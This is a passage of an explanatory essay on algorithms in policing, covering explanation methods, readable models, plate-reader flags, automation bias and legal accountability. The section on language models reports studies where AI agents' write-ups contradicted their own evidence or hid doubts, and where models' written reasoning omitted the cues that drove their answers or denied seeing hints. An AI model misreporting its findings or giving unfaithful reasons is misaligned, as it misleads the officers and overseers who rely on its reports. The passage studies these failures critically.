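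They built two surrogates. For the first, a program tried 4,000 random combinations of the predictors. For each combination, it kept about half of the predictors, replaced the others with their median values in every area at once, and recorded the average forecast. It then fitted a formula with one weight per predictor, giving more influence to combinations that stayed close to the real data. The second surrogate measured the effect of location. The program moved five to ten areas at a time to the coordinates of other areas, left their crime history and other features unchanged, and recorded the average forecast.

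The researchers tested the surrogates on combinations they had held out. The weighted R² was 0.910 for the predictors and 0.906 for the locations, so each surrogate missed about 9% of the variation in the model's responses. These scores are for forecasts averaged over the city, so they don't measure how well a surrogate explains the forecast for one area. If having many shops raised the forecast by five crimes in half the areas and lowered it by five in the other half, the average would not change, and the surrogate would give shops no weight even though they affected the forecast in every area.

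The method also doesn't suit every model, because a linear surrogate could not capture how two of the neural networks responded to the predictors. The explanation for the XGBoost model changed little when the researchers added a neighboring area on the edge of the city. The three most important predictors stayed the same, and at least 19 of the 20 most sensitive areas stayed on the list.

Finally, they compared the explanation with a crime expert's views. Before seeing the results, the expert had picked the ten predictors they considered most relevant and outlined the zones of Hull they found most informative about crime patterns. These zones covered 58 of the 168 areas.

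| | Predictors | Areas |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | 10 of 30 | 58 of 168 |
| Top of the explanation's ranking | 10 | 20 |
| On both lists | 7 | 16 |
| Expected by chance | 3.3 | 6.9 |
| AUC of the whole ranking | 0.85 | 0.60 |

Both overlaps are well above chance. The researchers calculate that the overlap in areas would occur by chance only about once in 80,000 tries, but they note that this calculation treats the areas as independent. Neighboring areas aren't independent, so the true chance is probably higher.

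An AUC of 0.60 means that an area inside the expert's zones ranked above an area outside them only 60% of the time. The agreement comes entirely from the top of the list. If 16 of the first 20 areas were in the zones, the AUC among the other 148 areas must have been about 0.47 or 0.48, slightly worse than guessing.

### What an expert's agreement can't show

The expert judged crime in Hull and did not examine the model. Agreement with the expert therefore shows that an explanation looks sensible to someone who knows the city, but not that it is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes what the model does. Suppose police enter a station's address whenever they don't know where a crime took place, and the model has learned to forecast a lot of crime around the station. A faithful explanation would list closeness to the station as an important predictor. No expert would list that, so the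 explanation would score lower than an unfaithful one that named recent burglaries instead.

For the areas, the expert and the surrogate measured different things. The expert marked places that were informative about crime, while the surrogate measured how much the average forecast changed when a place moved on the map.

Agreement between experts and the model is also weak evidence that a link is real. Experts learn where crime happens partly from police records, which the model also learned from. If residents of one district rarely report burglaries, both may overlook the burglaries there. Mohammadi and Aslansefat make no claim about causes, and they say their location results describe how the fitted model responds to this kind of test.

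An explanation method can be tested on a model whose workings are already known, such as one built to use five features and ignore the rest. The researchers recommend such tests as future work. A good result would show that the method can be faithful, but not that it was faithful to the Hull model.

### Models that people can read

Rudin's solution is to stop explaining opaque models and use readable ones instead. One example comes from a program called CORELS, which searches for a short list of rules that fits the data well. It charges a penalty for each rule, so it might add one only if that lowered the error rate by at least one percentage point. From records in Broward County, Florida, it produced a complete model for predicting whether someone will be arrested within two years:

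1. If the person is 18 to 20 and male, predict an arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offenses, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and has similar error rates on the same data.

Another program uses points to estimate the chance of arrest within three years of release. It adds points for youth and for various kinds of prior arrests, and subtracts one for people aged 40 or over. With no prior arrests, a 22-year-old gets one point, which corresponds to a 50% chance, and a 45-year-old gets minus one, which corresponds to 11.9%.

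Short models require fewer entries, which leaves less room for clerical errors. If clerks make a mistake in 1% of entries, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of containing at least one mistake, and the person it describes may never find out. A reader can also see what a short model leaves out. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges are supposed to take that into account themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know it's left out.

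Defenders of complex models reply that these models find patterns that simple ones miss. Sometimes they do, as in the robbery example, where a bus stop raised the risk only near a bar. Rudin answers that when a pattern improves predictions, a researcher can often build it into a readable model, for instance as a rule about bars near bus stops. Rudin concedes that this can take a lot of expert time and computing power, and that readability is harder to define for images.

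Rudin argues more broadly that complex models are seldom much more accurate than simple ones when the data consists of meaningful features in a table. Some of the evidence comes from work on New York's electrical grid, where algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Being able to read the models helped the team find errors in the data and correct false assumptions, which improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

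### Are complex models more accurate?

*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (2020), which Rudin co-wrote, is the most direct test for criminal justice. It compared readable and opaque models on data from Florida and Kentucky. Several readable models, some of which fit in a simple table, predicted new offenses as well as the opaque ones and better than COMPAS or the Arnold PSA, another score used before trial.

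Other researchers have found more of a trade-off. Ingram, Gursoy and Kakadiaris (2022), in *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models*, compared models on parole data from Georgia and found that none was consistently best on accuracy, fairness and readability. This is consistent with Rudin's main point that a trade-off isn't inevitable, but it means a police force or parole board has to test readable models on its own data.

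The evidence for opaque models is weaker than it looks from their scores. Kozhevnikova, Yukhnenko and colleagues (2025), in *Machine learning for violence prediction*, reviewed 38 studies with 40 opaque models that predict violence, most of them for violent crime. Reported AUCs ranged from 0.68 to 0.99. The reviewers judged that 31 of the studies had a high risk of bias, and they recommended none of the models for use.

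One common problem was too little data. The reviewers wanted at least 20 violent cases for every variable, because a flexible model with fewer can easily learn chance patterns. Half of the models had fewer than ten per variable. The study behind the Brazilian model with an AUC of 0.99 didn't report how many violent cases it had. Only eight of the 38 studies reported whether the predicted risks matched the actual ones, for example whether about 20% of people with a predicted risk of 20% went on to be violent.

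Just three studies tested a model on data from another place or period. These are the results for three models from two of those studies:

| Model | Original AUC | AUC elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, tested in a later period | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| XGBoost, six-month forecast, tested in another place | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| XGBoost, two-year forecast, tested in another place | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Both XGBoost models come from the Florida and Kentucky study and may have learned patterns that held only where they were trained. The study suggests training models separately for each location, whether or not they are readable.

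The review can't show which kind of model is better, because it excluded readable models. Kozhevnikova and colleagues say that opaque methods often perform better in general, but point out that most of the studies they reviewed used routine records, where complex models are unlikely to have an advantage. In one of those studies, a random forest did no better than ordinary regression at predicting sexual reoffending. Kozhevnikova and colleagues advise keeping opaque models for large and complex data, which is close to Rudin's position. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's stricter proposal that anyone using an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects lives should first have to prove that no readable model is about as accurate.

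Simple models also came close to complex ones in forecasts for places. In Newark, a regression with ten features was nearly as accurate as boosted trees, and in Dallas a random forest did only slightly better than a count of past robberies. A readable model would be a reasonable default for that kind of data. Complex models are easier to justify when the input is text, such as the wording of crime reports, because no short list of features can include every phrase that might link two crimes.

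Researchers may sometimes apply an explanation method to a model that is already readable. Judd and colleagues used Shapley values to explain their support vector machine, but the settings they list suggest it was linear. If so, its score is a weighted sum of the features, and an analyst could read the weights instead.

Readable models still leave some doubts. Several can be equally accurate but imply different reasons for a prediction, as the Hull models might. The three rules from Florida also predict arrests, which depend on police activity as well as people's behavior. But a defendant can at least see that the score depends on age and past offenses, and can dispute it.

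### Language models that analyze crime data

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, can act as agents that search databases, write and run analysis code, and then describe their findings in ordinary English. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (2026) lists summarizing reports and describing the trends in a chart among possible uses for British police. These descriptions can read like a human analyst's memo, so they seem much easier to check than 500 trees.

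In *AutoGen-Driven Multi-Agent Framework for Iterative Crime Data Analysis and Prediction* (2025), Fatima, Zubair and colleagues had three agents discuss Chicago's crime data for 100 rounds. One analyzed the data, one criticized the analysis, and one forecast future crime. All three used a small version of Llama 2, an early language model. In round 50, the analysis listed yearly crime totals for 2013 to 2018, from a low of 107,749 in 2014 to a high of 143,591 in 2017.

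The agent meant to find mistakes repeated these totals but wrote that crime was highest in 2013, with 121,774, and lowest in 2018, with 123,772, even though the 2013 figure is smaller. In the same round, the forecasting agent predicted trouble in Parkdale, a neighborhood in Toronto.

Fatima and colleagues report that the agents improved greatly, with the analyst's score rising from 0.07 to 0.94. The score gave bonuses for words such as "crime" and "hotspot", deducted points for repetition, and added 0.5 × (1 − e^(−0.05 × round)). That last term rises from 0.02 in the first round to almost 0.50 in the hundredth whatever the agent writes, which accounts for more than half of the improvement. The score did not measure accuracy or insight, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not check the forecasts against actual outcomes.

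Newer models are far more capable, but they can write conclusions that don't match their evidence. Semenov and Dorofeev (2026) tested 16 of them in *Kierston & KierstonBench*, using simulated records for Allentown, Pennsylvania. The simulation generates the daily lives of about 125,000 invented residents and the phone, bank and license plate records they would leave. Because the researchers know what every resident did, they can check each answer against the truth, which is rarely possible with real police files. They also saved the models' searches and code.

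Most of the models handled many routine tasks, such as matching a license plate to a person. Five tasks asked who had committed a staged attack, such as a shooting or an abduction, and no model ever found the culprit. In 80 attempts, the models named the wrong people 53 times and declined to answer 26 times, and one run ended without an answer. Some of the simulated cases were designed to lack enough evidence, so declining can be the right response. Each model tried each task only once, so small differences between models are unreliable.

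The saved records show how some of the mistakes happened. In one shooting case, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 limited its search to phones that had contacted the network while the shots were being fired. The shooter's phone had disconnected a minute earlier, so this filter excluded the shooter at the start, and no later step added them back. In a school shooting, two Claude models favored armed adults who had left the area, but the simulated shooter was a student who had died there.

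Other errors appeared only in the write-up. In a missing-person case, Claude Opus 5 reported that the household's vehicles hadn't moved, although it had already retrieved plate readings showing one of them moving around the city. In the shooting cases, Claude models sometimes named suspects whom they had described as doubtful in their notes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol described people as "investigative leads" but submitted their names as its answer. An officer who saw only the submitted names would not have known about these doubts.

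GPT-6 Sol did better in the missing-person case. It identified the caller as the culprit because plate readings placed the caller's car on the road when the caller claimed to have been at home. Its answer also included the caveat that the readings didn't show who was driving. A person could verify both points from the records it cited.

### Whether written reasons are the real ones

A memo can match the records and still leave out what led the model to its conclusion. Language models often write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on these chains, describes experiments in which models changed their answers because of irrelevant cues, such as the order of the options in a multiple-choice question, then gave logical-sounding reasons that didn't mention the cues. In other experiments, models corrected a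 mistake internally but left it in the written steps. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases in which models denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably affected their answers.

Even if all the steps in a model's written reasoning are correct, a reader can't tell from reading them whether the model used them to reach the answer or wrote them to justify an answer it had already reached (*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, 2026). A stronger test is to change a step and see whether the answer changes. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier experiments of this kind, in which researchers cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it.

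The results differ between models and tasks. *Lie to Me* also cites a test in which three models trained to reason at length were much more faithful than ordinary ones, although the test used only one type of hint and one set of exam questions. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) accepts that a model's written steps may leave out much of the computation and still reveal something about how it reached its answer. The paper's main concern is that people will trust a model in important decisions because its reasoning looks faithful.

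Police could try a similar test on crime data. Suppose an agent analyzes the same month of burglaries twice and writes a memo each time, but the second set of instructions mentions that the chief suspects a gang on Elm Street. If only the second memo blames the gang, and it cites patterns in the data without mentioning the chief, its stated reasons are incomplete. The department would have to run both versions several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If adding the chief's remark didn't change the memos, the test would rule out the remark as an influence but wouldn't show what else the agent had relied on.

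## What officers and analysts can check when a system flags something

The people who act on a flag usually see only a small part of what produced it. An officer using PredPol's forecasts got a map with boxes on it. An analyst using Patternizr gets a list of similar crimes, ten at a time. License plate readers, which photograph passing cars and convert the plates to text, can send an alert to a screen in a patrol car.

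A system's display can leave out most of what an officer or analyst needs to judge a flag. A box on a map doesn't show how often earlier boxes were right, or whether this one reflects three recent burglaries or a nearby bar. The top result on a ranked list is only the best of the candidates, and the list has a top result even when the file contains no true match. An alert about a car doesn't show how many innocent drivers set off the same alert.

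How much someone can check also depends on how much time they have. An analyst with two burglary reports can call a detective and return to them the next day. An officer following a car on a highway may have a few minutes before it takes an exit, and has to drive at the same time.

### Two reports or millions of plate readings

Some flags are easy to check quickly. Plate readers help police find stolen vehicles, as Greenwood (2026) notes in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*. When one flags a stolen car, the officer can compare the plate on the road with the one in the photo and ask a dispatcher whether the theft report is still open.

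A link between two crimes takes longer to check, but an analyst can still do it. When Patternizr matched two drill thefts involving hypodermic needles, the analyst could read both reports and see the resemblance. A flag for a "suspicious" trip is harder to check because a trip is unusual only in comparison with other people's trips. The officer would need to know what thousands of other drivers did and how many of them were smuggling.

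| | Two similar thefts | A "suspicious" trip |
|---|---|---|
| Are the inputs right? | Read both reports | Check the plate photos, and find out which roads had no readers |
| Why did the system flag it? | The shared details are in the reports | Requires the rule and other drivers' trips |
| Is the flag right? | DNA or a confession may settle it | A search may find contraband, but an empty car doesn't show that earlier trips were innocent |

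### The Border Patrol's vehicle flags

*Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns* (Tau and Burke, 2025), an Associated Press report, describes the US Border Patrol's network of cameras, often hidden in traffic barrels, and an algorithm that flags vehicles by where they came from, where they were going and which route they took. Agents look at the flagged vehicles and may ask local police to stop them. The police then typically cite a minor traffic violation. The report draws on interviews with eight former officials, who spoke anonymously, and thousands of pages of court and government documents.

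The agency also uses readers that belong to others. For a time, it had access to at least 1,600 readers in 22 states through one company, Flock Safety. Flock told the AP that it had paused its pilot programs with the agency.

The program's existence is well documented. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), the Border Patrol's parent agency, described it in a budget request for 2024 as a system that helps identify "travel patterns indicative of illegal border related activities". Much less is known about how it chooses vehicles. Tau and Burke could not find out how the algorithm defines an odd route or a quick turnaround. They report that agents have treated back roads, rental cars and short trips to the border region as suspicious, all of which are common among people who aren't smuggling.

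CBP told the AP that plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks, and that a strict policy framework, federal law and the Constitution govern their use. It declined to describe specific operations, citing national security.

In one of the best-documented stops, a Bexar County deputy pulled over Alek Schott in March 2022 at the Border Patrol's request. Schott had driven from Houston to Carrizo Springs, Texas, stayed overnight about 80 miles from the border, and was on his way home. Deputies held him for more than an hour, searched his truck and found nothing. According to court records, the federal agents knew he had met a colleague that morning and gone with her to a business meeting. They therefore already had an innocent explanation for the trip.

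Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) attributes the stop to AI-powered plate readers. The evidence described by Tau and Burke shows that agents watched travel patterns through plate scans and other technology, but it does not establish whether an algorithm singled Schott out first. The AP also obtained more than 70 pages of group chats in which agents and Texas deputies traded tips about quick trips to the border and back. Some flags may therefore be little more than an agent's hunch based on better data than agents used to have.

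In September 2026 a federal jury found the county liable. According to *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026), the verdict centered on evidence that Schott had not committed the stated traffic violation and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The verdict doesn't show how accurate the Border Patrol's flags are.

### The missing readings in New Orleans

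In October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union published another driver's account in Stanley (2026), *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns*. Grace Knowles was driving from New Orleans toward Florida in September 2025 when an officer stopped her, saying she had stayed in the left lane too long. He asked for proof that she had been in New Orleans. When she showed him a pamphlet from a whiskey museum, he relaxed and told her her plate had shown "suspicious travel patterns". He said he had thought she was lying because his system had no readings of her car in New Orleans.

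Knowles says the officer let her look at his screen. It showed a heat map of the United States with circles where cameras had photographed her car, and clicking on a circle brought up a photo of her plate. An officer can use such photos to check the recorded readings, but not to find out why others are missing.

A missing plate reading is evidence that a car did not take a route only if the cameras there would probably have caught it. If Knowles had passed three readers that each catch 90% of plates independently, the chance of no reading would be 0.1%. If the officer's system had no access to readers on her route, the chance would be 100%, and even drivers who truthfully said they had visited New Orleans that way would appear to be lying. A map that shows only readings would look the same in both cases.

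Stanley writes that a surveillance system had decided Knowles's travel was suspicious. Her account doesn't establish this, because the officer may have looked at the map and decided that himself. It's also unclear whose system it was. The officer told her he was with the FBI, and Stanley says only that the stop may have been part of the Border Patrol's program.

### Financial records

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS ‘Predictive Policing’ Unit is Analyzing Americans’ Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol units also analyze financial activity and pass the results to local police. The main evidence is a government document that a driver named Kyle Olson received during his criminal case in Montana. In passages quoted by Techdirt's *DHS Feeding Citizens’ Bank Records To Predictive Policing Units To Find Drivers* (2026), an agent on a "Predictive Intelligence Targeting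 Team" describes reviewing restricted databases and seeing "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity".

Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data* reports that the agent also reviewed Olson's arrest and criminal history, and sent the information to the Montana Highway Patrol. A sergeant stopped Olson in May, citing an obstructed license plate. Authorities charged him with driving under the influence, and later with possession with intent to distribute over marijuana found in his vehicle.

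The quoted passages describe only an agent reviewing databases. Techdirt concludes that the government feeds bank records in bulk to an algorithm, which may be true. 404 Media found such teams in two of the Border Patrol's 20 sectors. CBP would not say whether there are more, which kinds of financial activity the teams look at, or whether they get warrants first. A spokesperson called the work "intelligence-informed analysis", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *CBP is surveilling and detaining drivers with suspicious driving patterns*.

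The roadside officer is the last person who can question such a flag, but may know the least about it. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that federal agents watch travel patterns, and added, "I just know that they have a lot of toys". An agent may pass on a weak tip expecting the officer to catch any mistake, while the officer assumes the agent has checked it.

### Accepting and dismissing a computer's advice

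Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without checking it properly. It can also lead people to miss a problem because no alert appeared. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) reports both effects in a simulated flight task. Students monitored gauges, some with a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without one. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two-thirds of the time, even though accurate gauges contradicted it.

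A computer's ranking can influence professionals too. Fingerprint examiners often work from a list of candidates that a computer has ranked by similarity. Dror, Wertheim and colleagues (2012), in *The Impact of Human–Technology Cooperation and Distributed Cognition in Forensic Science*, put 3,680 such lists into the normal casework of 23 examiners and varied the position of the true match. False identifications were more likely near the top of the list, even when the true match was farther down. Analysts who read ranked lists of burglaries may make the same mistake, and they have less detailed evidence to compare than fingerprint examiners do.

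People also dismiss good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched a forecasting program make mistakes were less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it do better than a human forecaster.

In an experiment with 124 Dutch police officers, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *"Just like I thought"*, found that officers trusted and followed AI recommendations that agreed with their own judgment. Explanations had no detectable effect on their trust, although a study of this size could miss a small effect. If officers behave this way at work, they will scrutinize a flag least when it confirms what they already believe, even if that belief is a prejudice.

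In real cases in Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomized whether judges saw the Arnold PSA risk score when deciding on pretrial release. *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) found that the score had little overall effect on the judges' decisions. A later analysis, *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues), found that seeing the score didn't significantly improve the accuracy of decisions about cash bail. The algorithm's recommendations on their own generally did worse than the judges, so the judges may have been right to give them little weight.

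Explanations can make people worse at catching a system's wrong outputs. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. People who saw a short, clear formula were better at predicting what the model would do, but seeing a model's inner workings made people worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because there was too much information to take in. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reports other experiments, in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

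Neither of those studies involved police, and neither shows that readable models are useless. An auditor who has a week to study a formula can learn a lot from it, even though it would only distract an officer who has two minutes.

A department can't tell how good its reviewers are from the share of flags they accept. Suppose three reviewers each receive the same 100 flags, of which 20 are right:

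| Reviewer | Right flags accepted | Wrong flags accepted | Precision after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts nearly everything | 18 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 20% |
| Rejects nearly everything | 2 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 20% |
| Checks the records | 18 of 20 | 8 of 80 | 69% |

Neither of the first two reviewers improves on the 20% precision of the original flags, even though they seem to be opposites. The third does better by treating right and wrong flags differently, which requires information that distinguishes them.

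### Why a search can seem to confirm a flag

Suppose 100,000 cars use a highway and 1% of them carry drugs. A system flags 2,000 cars for making a quick trip to the border, but in this example, quick trips have nothing to do with drugs. Police search every flagged car and no others:

| | Cars | Carrying drugs | Searched | Drugs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 2,000 | 20 | 2,000 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 98,000 | 980 | 0 | 0 |

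The police can truthfully report that the system led to 20 seizures and that every seizure came from a flagged car. The other 980 cars leave no record. If developers then train a new model on the seizures, all its examples of smugglers will be people who made quick trips to the border.

When police search a group of people more often, they find more, just as they do when they patrol a district more often. Comparing finds per search would correct for this, but a list of arrests doesn't show how many searches found nothing.

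A stop can also uncover an offense unrelated to the flag. Any traffic stop might catch a drunk driver, so Olson's charge of driving under the influence is no evidence that financial patterns reveal drug dealing. The marijuana is better evidence, but the agent had also looked at Olson's criminal history, which may have been the more useful clue. One case can't show how many people with similar finances had nothing illegal in their cars.

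Arrests are an especially poor measure of success, because a department that counts them would record a stop as a success even if prosecutors never charged the driver. In February 2025 a police officer in Kingsville, Texas, stopped Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, a driver for a small trucking company, at the Border Patrol's request. Tau and Burke report that a search found no contraband, but the officer arrested him on suspicion of money laundering because he was carrying thousands of dollars in cash. His employer said the money came from customers who usually pay in cash. Prosecutors never charged him and dropped their attempt to keep the money and the truck.

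Officials' accounts of how often these stops succeed vary widely. A former agent in California told the AP that the plate-reader program found contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns looked suspicious. A former official in another sector knew of no successful stops based on plate patterns alone. After searching Schott's truck, the deputy told him that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", which Schott's lawyers took to mean that most searches find nothing.

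These statements could all be sincere, because they describe different places and perhaps different things. If software flags 1,000 cars, agents pass 100 of them to the police, and the police search 20 and find contraband in 17, the success rate is 85% per search but 1.7% per flag. Without the underlying counts, nobody can tell which of these rates the agent's figure resembles.

Failed searches may not change anyone's mind either, because an officer can conclude that the driver had already delivered the drugs or had hidden them well. If officers count finds as evidence for the system but don't count empty searches against it, the system will seem to work however inaccurate its flags are.

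### What a reviewer needs

A useful review starts with the source records. For a flagged trip, these are the plate photos, their times, and a map of the cameras that could have seen the car. The reviewer should also see anything that supports an innocent explanation, such as Schott's business meeting. Analysts who used the crime linkage tool LATIS often went back to the full records, which suggests they wanted this kind of access.

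The reviewer also needs the base rate. Suppose 1,000 drivers a week make an overnight trip like Schott's and five of them carry contraband, a rate of 0.5%. Even if flagged drivers are four times as likely to carry it as the whole group, 98% of them have none. An officer who knew this would probably treat the flag as a weak clue.

Past precision should be reported separately for each kind of flag. A system might be right 60% of the time about stolen cars and 2% about odd routes, and an average of the two would mislead about both. The reviewer should see the counts as well as the percentage. One find in ten searches is consistent with a true rate from under 1% to over 40%, and ten finds in 100 searches narrows the range to roughly 5% to 18%.

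The Border Patrol's secrecy makes these counts hard to collect. The deputy who stopped Schott testified that he typically describes a federal tip in his reports as "prior knowledge" from another agency. At least one member of the deputies' group chats set messages to disappear. If deputies don't record in their reports which stops began with a plate-reader flag, an auditor can't work out how often the flags were right.

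Comparing flagged cases with others would show whether the flag is informative. At official border crossings, where customs officers can search cars without suspicion, U.S. Customs and Border Protection has examined randomly chosen vehicles to estimate how many violations its usual selection misses. Police on an ordinary highway can't search drivers at random, but they could compare flagged cars with unflagged ones searched after similar traffic stops on the same road. Because officers choose which drivers to search, the two groups might differ in other ways. Links between crimes are easier to test. A department could mix randomly chosen pairs of crimes into an analyst's list, without marking them, and see how many of the random pairs the analyst accepts.

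Airport security software already inserts images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags to test whether screeners notice them. Police could measure automation bias in the same way by inserting links they know are wrong, as long as someone removed them before a detective acted on them.

Finally, reviewers have to be free to reject a flag. An officer who ignores a federal tip may be blamed if the car turns out to be carrying drugs, but may face no consequences for searching an innocent driver. Supervisors can reduce that pressure by accepting reasonable rejections and asking for a short written reason. They also need to follow up a random sample of rejected flags, for instance by checking whether later evidence linked two crimes that an analyst had judged unrelated. Otherwise the department will learn only about the flags its reviewers accepted.

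## Who must disclose, explain and answer for a result

Suppose a linkage program wrongly attributes three burglary arrests to a man because he shares a surname and birth date with the person who was arrested. A model flags him, an officer stops him near a burgled house, and a search turns up a crowbar. A prosecutor charges him with carrying burglary tools. At least six parties contributed to this result, and each can blame another.

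Each party that produces or uses a result can deny responsibility for it. The county that owns the arrest records can say they were correct when it sent them. The software company can say it only organizes its customers' data, as Palantir says of the Nectar system in Bedfordshire. The police force can say the software only advises and an officer makes every decision, while the officer can say his department approved the system. The prosecutor can say the charge rests on the crowbar. The judge may consider only whether the officer acted reasonably, and the officer may have done so.

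Officers often could not explain a tool's flag. *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* (Laperruque, 2026) describes an American immigration officer who testified about a raid based on a lead from ELITE, a Palantir tool that scores how likely a person is to be at an address. According to Laperruque, the officer didn't know what data the tool's recommendations came from.

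American courts have sometimes held no one in such a chain responsible. In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers arrested a man on a warrant that a neighboring county had withdrawn months earlier without updating its database. The Supreme Court let prosecutors use the drugs and gun the officers found because the mistake was someone else's isolated carelessness. In Britain, South Wales Police couldn't fully check its facial recognition software for bias because the manufacturer kept the training data confidential. The Court of Appeal accepted in 2020 that the company might have commercial reasons for this, but ruled that the force couldn't pass on its own legal duty to consider discrimination.

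### Trade secrets, police secrets and missing records

Companies keep formulas secret so that competitors can't copy them. A Palantir (2024) service description for British government buyers carries a notice that all its sheets contain trade secrets. Courts can reasonably address this by letting a defense expert examine the program under an order not to share it. A New Jersey appeals court did that in 2021 with software that analyzes mixed DNA samples. The defendant still has to find and pay an expert.

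Police have different reasons for secrecy. A smuggler who learns that a quick trip to the border triggers a flag will stay another night, and a burglar who sees tonight's map can work elsewhere. Case files also name victims and informants. These are good reasons to withhold a rule still in use, or to show it only to a judge, but much weaker reasons to withhold totals. A smuggler can't learn how to avoid a flag from a report that police searched 100 flagged cars and found contraband in six.

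The hardest barrier is the lack of any record that police used a tool, because a lawyer can't ask for something nobody has mentioned. Laperruque discusses "parallel construction", in which police find a suspect by one method and then give a different, lawful reason for the stop. A Chicago police training slide on facial recognition advised officers, "Do not let the software become exculpatory evidence." The Texas deputy who wrote "prior knowledge" in his reports when he meant a federal tip also left the real source out of the record, whatever his motive.

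Sometimes a police force doesn't know what software its officers are using. Officers at London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) used Auror, a platform on which shops share reports and video of shoplifting, for 18 months without the force's approval. Heaton (2026) reports in *Free to use, never approved* that the officers opened about 500 accounts and, in nine months of 2024, uploaded details of 179 people, three of them under 18. Britain's data regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued a reprimand and an enforcement notice in October 2026, two years after the officers stopped using Auror.

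### Whether a flag can justify a stop

In the United States, police need "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone briefly and the stronger "probable cause" to make an arrest or do most searches. Under *Terry v. Ohio* (1968), reasonable suspicion requires "specific and articulable facts" about the person. Judges have not defined either standard as a percentage.

Berman (2020), in *Individualized Suspicion in the Age of Big Data*, asks what should happen if a model known to be 80% accurate predicts that a particular car is carrying drugs. Courts have generally refused to treat statistics alone as enough to justify a search. A judge would probably reject a warrant to search a student's room based on a study that found drugs in 60% of the rooms on campus, even though many lawful searches have a lower chance of success.

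Some scholars think judges should accept such evidence if the probability is high enough. They argue that relying on a number would give officers less opportunity to act on prejudice, and that better predictions would mean fewer searches of innocent people. Berman replies that accuracy is necessary but never enough, because the rule also protects dignity, autonomy and fair procedure.

Both sides therefore need to know how accurate the flag is, and "80% accurate" is ambiguous. It could mean that 80% of flagged cars carry drugs, which would make the flag strong evidence. It could also mean that the model's sensitivity and specificity are both 80%, in which case only about 4% of flagged cars carry drugs if 1% of all cars do. A judge who hears the first meaning when the witness intends the second will overestimate the chance that a flagged car carries drugs by a factor of about 20.

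An officer seldom has to defend a flag on its own. In April 2026, the Supreme Court reversed a Washington, D.C., court that had set aside some of an officer's reasons for a stop before weighing the rest. Law360's *Justice Jackson Faults Quick Reversal In DC Stop Case* explains that judges must consider all the circumstances together. A weak flag could therefore help justify a stop when combined with other weak facts. But the same facts could be counted twice. If an algorithm flagged a car because it was a rental on a back road, an officer who cites the flag, the rental and the back road is still citing only two facts.

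Forecasts about places raise a similar problem. In *Illinois v. Wardlow* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court held that judges may count a high-crime location toward reasonable suspicion, but the location alone isn't enough. Keene (2026), in *(Mis)judging Suspicion*, argues that the label "high-crime" can act as a proxy for race. A forecast could make the label look more objective while relying on the same uneven police records. According to Criminal Legal News, California's highest court has ruled that being in a high-crime area and trying to avoid the police aren't enough for reasonable suspicion, even together.

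Federal appeals judges argued about predictive policing in the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Curry* (2020). Officers had searched Billy Curry as he walked near an apartment complex where someone had fired shots less than a minute earlier. By nine votes to six, the court ruled that the emergency didn't justify a search without suspicion, so prosecutors couldn't use the gun the officers found. Judge Harvie Wilkinson wrote in dissent that the majority had "delivered a gut-punch to predictive policing", as quoted in ABA Journal's *4th Circuit spars over predictive policing*.

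That seems overstated. The ruling concerned what officers may do to a person once they arrive, and a department can still use forecasts to decide where to send officers. Momi reads *Curry* as unfavorable to basing stops on place forecasts, but notes that courts have largely not answered the question.

Courts have left the question unanswered partly because police can usually avoid it. Under *Whren v. United States* (1996), a traffic stop is lawful if the officer saw any traffic violation, whatever the real motive. Almost every driver eventually drifts over a line or signals late. A prosecutor can then defend the stop without mentioning the model's flag, so no judge tests whether the flag was reliable.

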